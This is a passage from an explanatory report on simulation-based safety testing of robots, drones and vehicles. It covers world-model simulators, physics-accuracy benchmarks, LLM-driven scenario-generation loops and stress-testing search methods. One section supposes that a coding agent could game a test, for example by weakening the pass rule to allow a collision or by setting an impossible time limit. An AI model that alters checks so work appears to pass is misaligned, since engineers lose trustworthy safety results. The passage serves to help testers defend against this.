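To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. A tester describes a change in words, and the editor applies it to the overhead picture. Another version of Veo 2 then generates the three missing camera views, and the episode starts from these images. The researchers used four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could and ran five of the policies in them.

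For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the soft toys would matter least, the background more and a new object most. The real trials confirmed that order. The researchers measured the agreement using the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). This metric takes, for each item in a ranking, the largest real difference in success between that item and any other that the simulator misordered relative to it, then averages these differences over all items. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. The study's MMRV was 0.06, and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and results lie on a rising straight line, was 0.86.

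Neither measure requires the predicted success rates to match the real ones. A simulator that predicted success rates of 40%, 30% and 20% for policies that actually succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time would get a perfect score on both. A developer can use such a simulator to choose between two policies, but not to state how often either will fail.

The simulator also compared the five policies well when the background or the distractions changed. With new objects, all five did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart. The videos showed one reason for the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead.

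### Safety tests in generated scenes

Choromanski and colleagues also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. They left out plainly unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without simulation. Each remaining test combined a picture and a request, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, judging the danger had to require both the picture and the request, and something had to be ambiguous, such as which bottle the user meant or whether a person was in the way.

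The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. When Choromanski and colleagues set up both scenes with real props, the real robot behaved the same way. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real hazards. But the paper reports examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how many of the simulator's warnings are false alarms. It also doesn't show how often a policy that looks safe in the video would hurt somebody in reality, which matters more before deployment.

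The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and in one published sequence a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Eight-second runs are too short for many jobs, and the researchers hope to produce consistent runs of a minute or more in later work. They also want software to take over the scoring.

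### Why a convincing elephant can come with wrong brakes

Developers train most world models to generate frames that resemble recorded ones. An elephant's shape and skin cover thousands of pixels, so a model that draws them badly makes large errors in training. Road grip isn't visible, and a car that stops half a metre too late looks almost the same as one that stops in time, so a model that gets braking wrong may make only small errors.

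Such an error could hide the collision at the warehouse's blind corner, worked out earlier, in which the robot needed 0.68 m to stop and had only 0.5 m. If a world model generated the braking as though the floor's friction coefficient were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the robot would stop in 0.41 m and pass the test, and the video would look just as good.

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error for driving. It combined CARLA, a simulator that draws the street, with CarSim, which computes tyre forces, suspension and shifts in weight. Together they produced reference videos for 10,080 combinations of vehicle, speed, manoeuvre, road grip, place and light. Twelve openly available video models generated five-second clips, and software worked out the vehicle's motion from the images.

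Ten of the twelve models came within 20% of the reference videos on the vehicle's path. None reached 92% of the reference on dynamics, which measures whether the tyres could have produced the motion and whether it changed correctly with speed and grip. Epona was the best at following the trend as conditions changed, but only 39% of its frames stayed within the tyres' limits, compared with 90% for the reference videos. Visual quality was a poor predictor of physical accuracy. DrivingWorld had the most accurate motion but ranked ninth for visual quality.

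The comparison isn't entirely even, because the driving models received the vehicle's path or poses as input, while the others received only a caption. All but one of the twelve had also trained on the benchmark's own data. The reference is itself a simulation with no other traffic, and Waymo's model wasn't tested.

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared videos from six models, including Genie 3, with motion-capture recordings of real objects. Each model was given a starting picture and a description. A falling ball should accelerate at 9.81 m/s², but the closest model reached 1.84 m/s², and the ball in Genie 3's video hardly accelerated. Genie 3's pendulum followed the mathematical form of a swing almost perfectly, but each full swing took 1.90 seconds instead of 1.06. Slow motion can't explain both results, because a video slowed enough to match the pendulum would still show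 the ball accelerating at about 3 m/s². This was the general version of Genie 3, without Waymo's extra training, so the figures don't measure Waymo's simulator, but they are a reason to test it.

Physics simulators make mistakes too, including the three that *GAUGE* covers. For a metal block sliding down a slope, the best simulator's error was smaller than the normal variation between real trials. For the bouncing ball, the error was almost 16 times as large as that variation, and for soft foam it was 10 to 15 times as large. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), robot arms succeeded 9 to 31 percentage points more often in a physics simulator than in reality, partly because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and slid away more easily. A tester can weigh the bin and correct its mass in the simulator's file. A world model usually has no such number to correct, so its developers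 have to retrain it with better data.

### Failures that turn into successes

Robot recordings mostly show tasks going well, and a model trained on them tends to generate successes too. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the prompt described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a clean lift with no visible sign of a mistake. This bias is especially harmful in testing because people run tests to find failures.

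Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often world models rate failed robot movements as successes. They altered successful movements, for example by weakening the grip or letting go too early, then ran them to see which failed. One world model rated 79% of 484 such failures in the LIBERO benchmark as successes. After further training on altered movements, both failed and successful, the figure fell to 30%, although repeats of the training gave results as high as 43%.

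The repair also raised the share of successful movements that the model rated as failures, from 31% to 38%. On another set of LIBERO tasks, the model could barely tell successes from failures. It rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. Xu and colleagues then tested video predictions for a real arm picking up and placing a cup. A model with extra training only on successes generated a success-like outcome for 27 of 30 failed movements. One model whose extra training also included failures did so for 10 of 30.

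*DreamTrue* (2026) shows how this bias affects predicted success rates. The line it fits to an ordinary world model's results implies that a policy that never succeeded would get a predicted success rate of about 9%. Extra training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real trials. Even the smaller error is far too large to distinguish a robot that fails once in a hundred runs from one that fails once in a thousand.

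Two smaller comparisons, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), also found that policies did better in the generated world than on real robots. Policies did worse in the Veo simulator than on real robots, so a tester can't correct every result by subtracting a few points.

### How closely newer models match real trials

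World models reproduce the ranking of robot policies more reliably than their success rates. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a world model, starting from images of real trials in RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies. The resulting order closely matched the real one, and the match improved as the number of trials grew. The evaluation took about 100 hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

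*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement (Pearson correlation 0.983, MMRV 0.002) for six policies from the same ranking, with 90 sessions each. But its world model received the action sequence from each real session, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. The actions may also have revealed the outcome, since an arm that misses an object often goes back for it. *RoboWorld* is the harder test because the policy chose every action based on what the world model had just generated. Both used a language model to judge success from the videos, which is another possible source of error.

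These results are least informative about tasks that involve delicate contact. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, finds that most standard tests involve reaching, pushing, rearranging, or picking up and placing rigid objects. Few cover threading cables, folding cloth or fitting a peg into a hole, where success depends on avoiding slips and jams. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 world models on robot videos and found that they shared weaknesses in modeling the effects of contact and how objects support one another. The survey also argues that a world model should indicate when its prediction for an action is unreliable. Without such a warning, testers cannot easily tell the robot's mistakes from the simulator's.

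### Physics for the motion, a generative model for the look

A developer can avoid some of these errors by leaving the motion to a physics simulator and using a generative model only for appearance. NVIDIA describes such a workflow for a warehouse robot. The developer writes one long prompt, and a planning agent divides it into steps. The software opens a 3D warehouse in Omniverse, NVIDIA's simulation platform, and creates a path for the robot between two points. It then finds crates or trolleys in a library, places two of them as obstacles, creates a new path around them and records the robot's drive on video.

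Cosmos Transfer, a generative model, then repaints the video as a sunlit fulfilment centre with polished floors and white walls. Cosmos Reason, a model that interprets video, assesses whether the result is suitable for training a navigation policy. Because Omniverse set the positions, the developer knows where each crate should be in every frame.

The same division of labour would suit the blind-corner test. An engineer could keep the worker's path and the robot's starting speed fixed, and change only the lighting, the worker's clothing or the shine of the floor. If the robot braked in dull light but not in glare, the engineer would have identified glare as a triggering condition, because nothing else had changed.

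NVIDIA's workflow produces training videos in which the robot follows a set animation, and no policy reacts to the repainted images. A test would need to repaint each image during the run, so that the policy could act on it before the simulator computed the next step. The repainting would also have to preserve the scene's geometry. If the generative model painted over the worker's legs, the robot might fail to brake for someone it couldn't see, and the simulator would record a collision caused partly by the repainting.

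A floor that looks wet in a simulator is no more slippery unless someone also lowers its friction. *VehDyn* links the two, so that when the road looks wetter in CARLA, the tyres have less grip in CarSim.

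## How does an agent run thousands of variations by itself?

Each scenario file gives one test, so to run thousands, developers connect the scenario generator and the simulator in a loop. A program requests scenarios from a language model, runs them, scores the results and uses the scores to choose the next request. Hodge and colleagues, whose circular room appears in earlier examples, built such a loop at the University of York and ran it all on one laptop.

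### The steps of the loop

The simulated robot has to visit numbered tiles along the wall in ascending order without touching the obstacles on the floor. It senses the room through seven lidar beams, none of which points backwards, so it can't detect what is behind it when it reverses. An episode ends when the robot reaches the highest-numbered tile, visits a wrong one or uses up 5,000 steps, but not when it hits an obstacle. Each scenario is a JSON file that places up to twenty tiles and up to ten obstacles, in addition to the five obstacles in every layout.

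| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Four layouts are drafted from descriptions of the room, the robot and the requirements | Language model (Qwen3-Coder 30B) |
| Validate | A check of format and data types, with repair of slips such as a missing bracket | Code |
| Criticise | A review of each layout against the requirements | Second language model (Nemotron 3 33B) |
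| Revise | A rewrite in response to the criticism | Qwen |
| Validate again | The same check, after which the layout goes into the history | Code |
| Simulate | 50 episodes per layout | Simulator and the robot's policy |
| Score | Counts of successes, timeouts, collisions and other measures | Code |
| Choose | A comparison of three scores with fixed thresholds | Code |
| Vary or explore | A rewrite of a layout that gave the robot trouble, or a draft of something different | Qwen |

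Language models do four of these nine steps. They could also choose what to do next based on the scores, but a threshold in code takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same scores.

Several design choices compensate for the limits of small models. When the researchers requested more than four scenarios at once, Qwen's files contained errors such as unmatched brackets, so the program requests four at a time. Qwen was also too lenient when reviewing its own layouts, so a different model acts as the critic. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how readily a model chooses less probable words, to 0.7 after looking at sets of eight scenarios produced at different settings.

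The descriptions in the prompt help Qwen avoid invalid obstacles. Without the description of the room, it produced obstacles of size 4, although the limit was 3. Without the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point.

To propose something new, the model also needs a record of earlier proposals. The prompt has no room for every old file, so the program keeps a short queue of text descriptions and drops the oldest as each new one is added. The model is instructed not to repeat scenarios in the queue, but it can propose older ones again. Hodge and colleagues warn that small models tend to repeat a few themes, and they suggest switching between models during a run to increase variety.

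### When to vary a scenario and when to move on

After 50 episodes of a layout, the program requests similar layouts if any of three conditions holds:

- the robot succeeded in 45 episodes or fewer;
- it collided more than 24 times;
- it visited, on average, less than 75% of the tiles.

Otherwise, the program requests something different. The researchers call these two choices exploiting and exploring. They picked the measures in a small preliminary experiment.

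These thresholds are much looser than the robot's safety requirement, which is zero collisions. If the robot finishes 46 episodes but hits obstacles 24 times, the program moves on to a different kind of layout. The collisions remain in the results, but the program doesn't test similar layouts for worse failures. In the warehouse, where one contact with the worker fails the test, the rule would have to trigger on a single contact and preferably on a near miss.

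Chance also affects the decision. If the robot completes a layout 92% of the time in the long run and the episodes are independent, five or more episodes will fail in about 37% of 50-episode batches. The program would therefore sometimes vary this layout and sometimes abandon it. Running more episodes per layout would make the choice more consistent but take proportionally more computing.

Qwen receives little information about why the robot failed. The scores mainly determine which of two prompts it gets, one with a layout to rewrite and one with the recent history. Hodge and colleagues plan to give Qwen more of the scores and a detailed log, so that the loop could detect, for example, that the robot fails only in the dark.

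Hodge and colleagues also noticed that Qwen occasionally rewrote a layout in which the robot had failed into one where the goal was easy to reach. Code could catch this by comparing the scores of the two versions and basing the next rewrite on the harder one.

### The comparison with random layouts

The robot failed more often, collided more often and took longer routes on the agent's 512 layouts than on 512 layouts from each of two random generators. It ran 50 episodes on each layout, or 25,600 per method. It succeeded in 82.0% of episodes with the random generator that placed 1 to 10 obstacles and 79.6% with the one that placed 5 to 10. Both random generators used 1 to 20 tiles.

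The agent's coverage of the room was narrower, with obstacles mostly along eight directions from the centre. It ignored other instructions besides the limit of ten obstacles. The prompt required it to vary the number of tiles and not simply place them in numerical order, but it usually chose twenty, and its descriptions of two of the three worst layouts mention tiles in sequence from 1 to 20.

The agent usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and the prompt may have encouraged this. It required obstacles that made navigation "as hard as possible" and defined success as visiting tiles 1 to 20 in order. A model that followed both instructions would choose those numbers.

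Comparing the two random generators gives a rough idea of how much the number of obstacles matters. If both draw evenly from their ranges, the second places two more obstacles on average than the first (7.5 instead of 5.5), and the success rate on its layouts was 2.4 percentage points lower. The number of tiles may matter more. Random layouts drawn evenly would average about ten tiles, half as many as the agent usually chose. If each tile carries the same risk of failure, a robot that completes 80% of ten-tile layouts will complete only 64% of twenty-tile layouts (0.8 × 0.8), wherever the obstacles are.

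The robot's routes also suggest that the agent's scenarios were longer rather than trickier. Measured against the shortest possible route, they were about as direct on the agent's layouts as on the random ones. This is weak evidence, because the researchers count the path length as zero whenever the robot visits a wrong tile.

The number of tiles could also explain why the robot typically ended with a higher reward on the agent's layouts, even though it failed on them more often. This result puzzled the researchers, who suspect that some rewrites had become too easy. But the robot earns one point for each correct tile, so a perfect run earns nearly 20 points with twenty tiles and nearly 10 with ten. It earned 19.6 on the agent's easiest layout.

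A better baseline would use a program to copy each of the agent's layouts, keeping the number of tiles and the number and sizes of the obstacles but shuffling their positions at random. If the robot failed just as often on the shuffled copies, crowding would explain the whole gain. If it failed less often, the difference would measure what the agent's placement contributed. Both sets should exclude layouts that broke the ten-obstacle limit.

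Even that comparison wouldn't show whether the loop helps. To test that, the researchers would need a third set of layouts, written by the same models from the same descriptions but without results from the simulator. If those layouts were just as hard, the gain would come from the prompt and not from learning between rounds.

### From a list of failures to triggering conditions

An engineer can't do much with a list of failing files without knowing what they have in common. Hodge and colleagues group the scenarios by score, look for recurring themes in Qwen's descriptions, and then compare the layouts. Their hazard report lists two triggering conditions. In one, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start makes the robot hesitate or swing back and forth until time runs out. In the other, obstacles leave a gap to a tile that is narrower than the robot. The robot has to reverse, and without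 a rear-facing lidar it hits an obstacle, a wall or the wrong tile.

The evidence for the first condition is weaker than it looks, because the two bad layouts that share the phrase about dense clusters also have the same name, and one is marked as a refined version of the other.

| | Original | Refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 50 episodes | 43 | 28 |
| Timeouts | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong tiles | 5 | 7 |
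| Collisions | 144 | 89 |

According to its description, the refined layout has fewer obstacles near the start, to give the robot a clear way out and reduce crashes. Crashes fell, but the robot got stuck far more often. Because the refined layout came from the first, the two aren't independent discoveries of the same weakness.

The descriptions also record the planned layout, which may differ from the layout in the file or from what stopped the robot. A program could test directly whether obstacles clustered near the start cause failures by counting those within a fixed distance of the start in all 512 files. If clusters are the cause, the robot should do worse on layouts with a high count than on others with the same total number of obstacles.

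The second condition raises a different doubt, because the task may be impossible if the only gap to a tile is narrower than the robot. Hodge and colleagues report that the robot can't tell when obstacles have boxed it in. It keeps trying until time runs out, or it pushes an obstacle aside. Ramming an obstacle is a real safety problem, but a timeout in a sealed corner is weak evidence of how well the robot navigates. Path-finding code could check before each run that a route exists, but the validation step in the York loop checks only the format and the data types.

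### Drone tests and files that people can review

The obstacles in the York files don't move, so this loop couldn't simulate a worker stepping out from behind a shelf. The researchers plan to add moving hazards later. *AutonomyLens*, a design from Saint Louis University, starts from conditions that change during a flight, but it is an early proposal without experimental results.

An *AutonomyLens* scenario file describes the drone's task, its surroundings, the people and vehicles moving around it, and the stresses on it, such as gusts or lost satellite reception. A developer can review the file before running it and keep successive versions, as with source code. A language model translates the file into the commands of a particular simulator, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the scenario for each one. The system fixes the timing of events and the random seeds (the numbers a simulator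 uses to generate chance events) so that runs are comparable. Each run produces a trace that lines up the drone's own data with the wind, the satellite signal, and the people and vehicles around it at every moment.

In the paper's example, a drone follows a missing person through a forested canyon. It loses the person near dense foliage, during gusts and poor satellite positioning. The system proposes an explanation and suggests further tests with stronger gusts, a different path for the person, or an earlier loss of positioning.

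Harsher tests like these may reveal worse failures, but the developer also needs milder tests to find the cause. The developer could repeat the flight with gusts alone, with poor positioning alone and with neither. If the drone loses the person only when both occur, the combination is the triggering condition. If it loses the person in calm air with good positioning, the foliage alone is enough to cause the failure.

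The researchers worry that a language model will give one neat explanation for a failure with several causes. They want each explanation to cite specific signals and times in the trace, and to mention other possible causes when the evidence is ambiguous. They also want rules for when to stop testing, since a loop can always generate another run. In their early interviews, practitioners indicated that automation could cut validation effort by 50% to 80%, but nobody has yet measured the saving with *AutonomyLens*.

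### Agents that build the simulation too

The York agent rearranged a room that people had already built. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* describes developers who also use AI agents to build the scene, which includes collecting 3D objects, connecting the physics to the graphics and checking that the scene behaves as intended.

NVIDIA released much of the software for this in the summer of 2026. In June, NVIDIA (2026) published agent skills that specify which tools to call, what to produce and how a developer can validate the result. In July, it announced libraries that let an agent generate camera, lidar and radar readings, run a physics engine, and convert engineering drawings into objects ready for simulation.

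An agent that builds a simulation needs measurements to check it against. In the warehouse, an engineer could require the simulated lidar to place the shelving 0.6 m away, and the cart to stop from 1.5 m/s in about 0.23 m on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The agent could then adjust the scene and rerun it until both distances matched. If the engineer asked only for "a realistic warehouse", the agent would have to judge the result from pictures, which don't show whether the cart brakes correctly.

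*Measuring Frontier Code Agents at Digital-Twin Scene Construction* (2026), a preprint, uses a target of this kind to evaluate the agents themselves. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, each get one photograph of a room, a catalogue of objects and a simulator, and have to rebuild the room. The eight rooms are simulated, so the researchers know where every object belongs. They score each copy against the original, so an agent can't improve its score by approving its own work. To score a copy of a real warehouse this way, somebody would first have to measure the building.

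Several companies sell large-scale automated testing, and most of what is known about these services comes from the companies themselves. *Applied Intuition wants to turn robotics into child's play* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Dana, a service that lets customers build and test autonomous machines using plain language. Applied Intuition claims that people with almost no technical background can use Dana to validate that a machine behaves safely. Its chief executive, Qasar Younis, wants one person to do work that now takes a team of five to eight engineers.

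Antioch (2026), a simulation company, advertises thousands of parallel evaluations. Its announcement quotes a customer at Amazon who found that simulated results closely matched physical tests, but gives no figures. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases open source tools and skills for devs*, three driving companies that use NVIDIA's software produce more than 300,000 renders and simulations a day. That figure measures output, and its value as evidence depends on how many of the runs tested what they were supposed to.

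### How small errors add up

If generating, criticising, revising, simulating and scoring each go right 95% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent, all five go right for about 77% of scenarios (0.95⁵). Out of 512 scenarios, about 116 would contain a mistake. Repeating each scenario 50 times doesn't help if the mistake is in the scenario file, because every episode uses the same file. To get 95% of scenarios through without a mistake, each step would have to be about 99% reliable. *PlannerForge* lost a similar share of its requests along the way, 17–22%.

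A loop that builds new variations from failures makes this problem worse, because faulty scenarios often look like failures of the robot. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios are impossible and the robot fails all 50. If it also fails 10% of the 950 sound ones, that adds 95 genuine failures. About a third of all failures would then be false alarms, although only 5% of the scenarios are faulty. The loop would base a third of its variations on impossible scenarios, and many of those variations would be impossible too.

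Mistakes that make a scenario too easy are harder to notice, since few engineers investigate a pass. In the earlier warehouse example, the worker had crossed the aisle before the robot arrived, and a loop would record that run as a success.

Another model can be added to check the work, but Hodge and colleagues warn that each extra step is another chance for error. In their own loop, the critic missed layouts with more than ten obstacles, and the validation code didn't catch them because it didn't count obstacles. The researchers now recommend that the code count them and, if there are more than ten, either request a new layout or keep ten at random. Requesting a new layout is safer. If the code removes half of a "dense cluster", the description will no longer fit the layout, and the researchers rely on those descriptions to explain failures.

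### Computing cost and logs

Running the simulator takes more computing than any other step in the York loop. The agent drafted its 512 scenarios in batches of four, which took 128 requests to a language model. If each scenario also needed one criticism and one revision, the total was 1,152 requests, while the simulator ran 25,600 episodes of up to 5,000 steps each. Because both models run on the laptop, there are no usage fees and no test data leaves the machine.

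If each episode took ten seconds (an illustrative figure), running 25,600 episodes one after another would take 71 hours. The York simulator runs eight layouts side by side, which would cut the time to about nine hours. Running more layouts at once on extra machines would shorten it further, but the agent would have fewer chances to use earlier results. At eight layouts at a time, the 512 layouts take 64 rounds, and the agent can use the results of each round in the next. If all 512 ran at once, it would have no earlier results to use.

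A fair comparison of methods should also count the time the language models take. Random generators produce layouts almost instantly, so a random method could test more layouts in the same number of hours.

Storing the logs is a separate problem. Hodge and colleagues didn't save the step-by-step logs of their episodes because the files were too large, and this leaves at least one of their results unexplained. On the third-worst layout, the robot's average reward was −40.2, yet the researchers counted only six collisions in 50 episodes. The published rules don't produce such a low score, because they deduct one point for a collision and at most three points per episode for movement. Perhaps the program counted each collision once but deducted a point at every step while the robot pushed against the obstacle. The log of one bad episode would show whether this happened.

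Testers can save the scenario file, the random seed and the exact versions of the policy and simulator for every run, and keep full logs only for failures and near misses. They can then repeat any other run if a question comes up later. This works only if the simulator reproduces a run exactly, which they should check before they delete any logs.

### When one agent writes both the scenario and the pass rule

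The warehouse file ended with a `pass_if` section, which required zero contacts and a finish within 60 seconds. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find ten scenarios that the robot fails, and lets the agent write the whole file. The robot starts 10 m from the corner at 1.5 m/s, so it needs almost seven seconds to get there. If the agent sets the time limit to five seconds, the robot fails every time, and the agent has done what the engineer asked without finding anything wrong with the robot. If the engineer instead asks the agent to improve the robot until it passes, the agent would find it easier to change `pass_if` to allow one contact than to fix the brakes.

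A misunderstanding can have the same effect. If the agent takes "the end of the aisle" to mean a point just before the crossing, it will put the finish line there in both the scenario and the pass rule. The robot will stop before it reaches the worker, and the test will record a success. Rereading the file wouldn't reveal a contradiction, because both parts contain the same mistake.

In the York loop, people chose the measures and thresholds, and code applies them, but Qwen may still be able to affect the results. The file it fills in has a field for the maximum number of steps, which is 5,000 by default. If the simulator uses that field, a lower value would turn slow successes into timeouts. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened, and the researchers could rule it out by setting a fixed value in the code.

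An engineer can write the pass rule from the safety requirement before the agent starts, and store it where the agent can't change it. The engineer can then try the rule on robots whose behaviour is known. A cart with its brakes disabled should fail at the blind corner, and one that moves at walking pace or less, with a short stopping distance, should pass. If the cart with disabled brakes passes, either the scenario never puts the worker in its way or the rule is too weak, and the engineer has to fix the problem before running the other 9,999 tests.

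## Which search methods find rare failures, and what do language models add?

Pass-or-fail results give a search little guidance. If the robot passes 1,000 tests, the results don't show which one came closest to a collision. Most search methods therefore score each test with a number that falls as the danger rises.

### The safety margin

Let x be a concrete scenario. At each moment t of an episode, the safety margin m(x, t) is the distance the robot has minus the distance it needs. The smallest margin becomes the score of the whole episode:

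ρ(x) = minₜ m(x, t)

The search has to find values of x for which ρ(x) is below zero. Testers define the margin ρ to suit the robot. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a competition in which a drone's flight counted as dangerous if the drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle. The margin there is the drone's smallest distance to any obstacle during the flight, minus 1.5 m.

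At the warehouse's blind corner, the robot must stop within d, its distance from the worker's path. Its stopping distance is v·r + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, r its reaction time and a its deceleration. The earlier calculation assumed an instant reaction and the hardest braking the floor allowed. If the robot instead takes 0.3 s to react and brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², to keep its load in place, its stopping distance from 1.5 m/s is 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 m. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 0.45 + 1.5 = 1.95 m.

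The worker in the test file comes into view at 2.0 m. The robot passes with a margin of 0.8 m on the dry floor but only 0.05 m on the wet one.

Suppose the tester doesn't know that the boundary is at 1.95 m and wants to find it to within a centimetre, for views between 0.5 and 5.0 m. Testing every centimetre takes 451 runs. Uniform random sampling needs about 900 runs, on average, to leave a gap that narrow around the boundary. A search that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs 11 runs, two to test the ends and nine to halve the range repeatedly.

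Using the size of the margin makes the search even faster. The margin is −1.45 m at the near end and 3.05 m at the far end, and a straight line between those two points crosses zero at 1.95 m. A third run can confirm this estimate. The method works so well because only one parameter varies and the margin grows steadily with it. With ten interacting parameters, the boundary is a surface of unknown shape, and the search needs a better strategy than halving.

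### Random sampling, evolution and Bayesian optimisation

Random sampling ignores earlier results. If one combination of parameter values in 10,000 fails, it takes 10,000 runs on average to find the first failure. The advantage of random sampling is that the tester knows how likely each scenario was to be drawn. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly by cutting each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and drawing one value from each slice.

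Evolutionary search often starts with such a sample. *SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, runs the first population of scenarios, scores each one and stores it in an archive. It then changes and combines the most critical scenarios to make the next population. When the budget runs out, it returns every archived scenario that broke the safety rule.

Combining two scenarios can expose a danger that neither parent shows. Suppose that in one parent, the warehouse robot moves at 2.0 m/s on a dry floor and the worker comes into view 2.0 m away, which leaves a margin of 0.07 m. In the other, the robot moves at 1.0 m/s on a wet floor and the worker comes into view 1.0 m away, which leaves a margin of 0.03 m. A child scenario with the first parent's speed and viewing distance and the second's wet floor has a margin of −1.27 m. Changing one parameter at a time from the middle of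 the table missed this kind of combination.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are too slow for large populations. After each run, a statistical model estimates the margin of every untried scenario and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program then runs the scenario that could plausibly be worst. For example, if it scores scenarios by subtracting twice the uncertainty from the estimate, one with an estimated margin of 0.4 ± 0.05 m scores 0.3, and one with 0.8 ± 0.5 m scores −0.2. The second runs next despite its larger estimated margin, because that estimate is much less certain. The method works best with few parameters, since the model needs enough runs to estimate how they interact.

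A faster simulator can also let a search try more scenarios in the same time. A single accurate drone simulation in the competition could take several minutes, so the test generator first used a simple path simulator to predict how close the drone would come to the obstacles. *SimFusion* trains a classifier to predict whether its fast simulator and its accurate one will agree on a scenario. It uses the fast one only when the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence.

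### Adaptive stress testing

The scenario with the smallest margin is often absurd. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search can almost always produce a collision like this, which no driver could avoid. The researchers therefore look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

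Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a game against the robot. At each time step, a reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. It receives one of three rewards:

- R_E, a fixed amount that is zero or more, if the episode ends in a failure;
- −d, if the episode ends safely, where d measures how far it was from a failure;
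- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p is the probability density of disturbance x in situation s.

Here x stands for the disturbance at one step rather than the whole scenario. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the episodes that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest reward. Suppose two collisions each depend on three events. In the first, the events have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.1, and their natural logarithms add up to −2.3. In the second, each event has a probability of 0.1 and the logarithms add up to −6.9, so the first collision earns the higher reward.

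The failure reward, R_E, has to be large enough that a collision scores higher than a safe episode. If R_E were zero, the second collision would score −6.9, while an uneventful episode with a log-likelihood of −1 that missed the worker by 2 m would score −3, so training would steer the program toward safe episodes. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets R_E to zero but adds a large fixed penalty for ending without a failure. In its example, a car approaches a crosswalk from 35 m away at 11.2 m/s, and the search controls a pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. The penalty is 100,000, plus an amount that grows with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

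Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search had no access to the software's internal workings, so it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed them to return to earlier moments. A second version of the method searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, didn't. A robot maker could use this version to look for dangers that a software update introduces.

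For cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the tree search used for aircraft, and did so more efficiently. But Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a program rewarded for likely behaviour may learn to choose only ordinary disturbances and never find a failure. The distance term normally guides the program. Without that term, other reinforcement learning methods failed on some versions of the crosswalk test, while Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with few useful rewards, still found collisions.

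The search results depend on the probabilities in the model. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of all the actors and can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar failures but not the most likely overall. If the warehouse model sets the probability of sudden stops too low, the search will neglect the case of the worker who stops halfway.

### What a language model adds and lacks

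All these algorithms search a space of situations that someone has already defined. A language model can generate situations outside that space, such as the worker with the trolley, because its training text describes many accidents. It can also give a one-sentence explanation of why a situation might be dangerous, which an engineer can check.

A language model is much worse at finding the value at which a pass turns into a failure. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) argues that language models waste computation by jumping between guessed numbers. Gallego had models write a program with gaps for the numbers and give a range and a first guess for each gap. A conventional optimiser then filled the gaps, and the model saw the tuned score before proposing its next program.

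In one task, the programs routed data between cloud services. The lowest cost was $213 with a language model alone, $317 with an optimiser tuning a hand-designed route, and $169 with both. In another task, one proposal scored −0.10 with the model's own numbers, the worst of the untuned proposals, so a search without tuning would have discarded it. After tuning, it scored 0.58 and was the best.

The same could happen to a good test idea. If the model proposes the worker who stops halfway but has him appear 5 m ahead, the robot stops easily and the idea looks harmless. But none of Gallego's tasks involved robots, and some of the combined method's advantage may come from evaluating each proposal about 100 times, compared with once for the language model alone. He estimates that tuning adds 10–100% to the running time when an evaluation takes seconds and a call to the model takes minutes. At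 three minutes per drone flight, 100 runs would take five hours for every idea.

A language model doesn't sample scenarios with known probabilities, so if 30% of its scenarios cause a collision, that figure can't be converted into an accident rate.

### Dividing the work between a model and an optimiser

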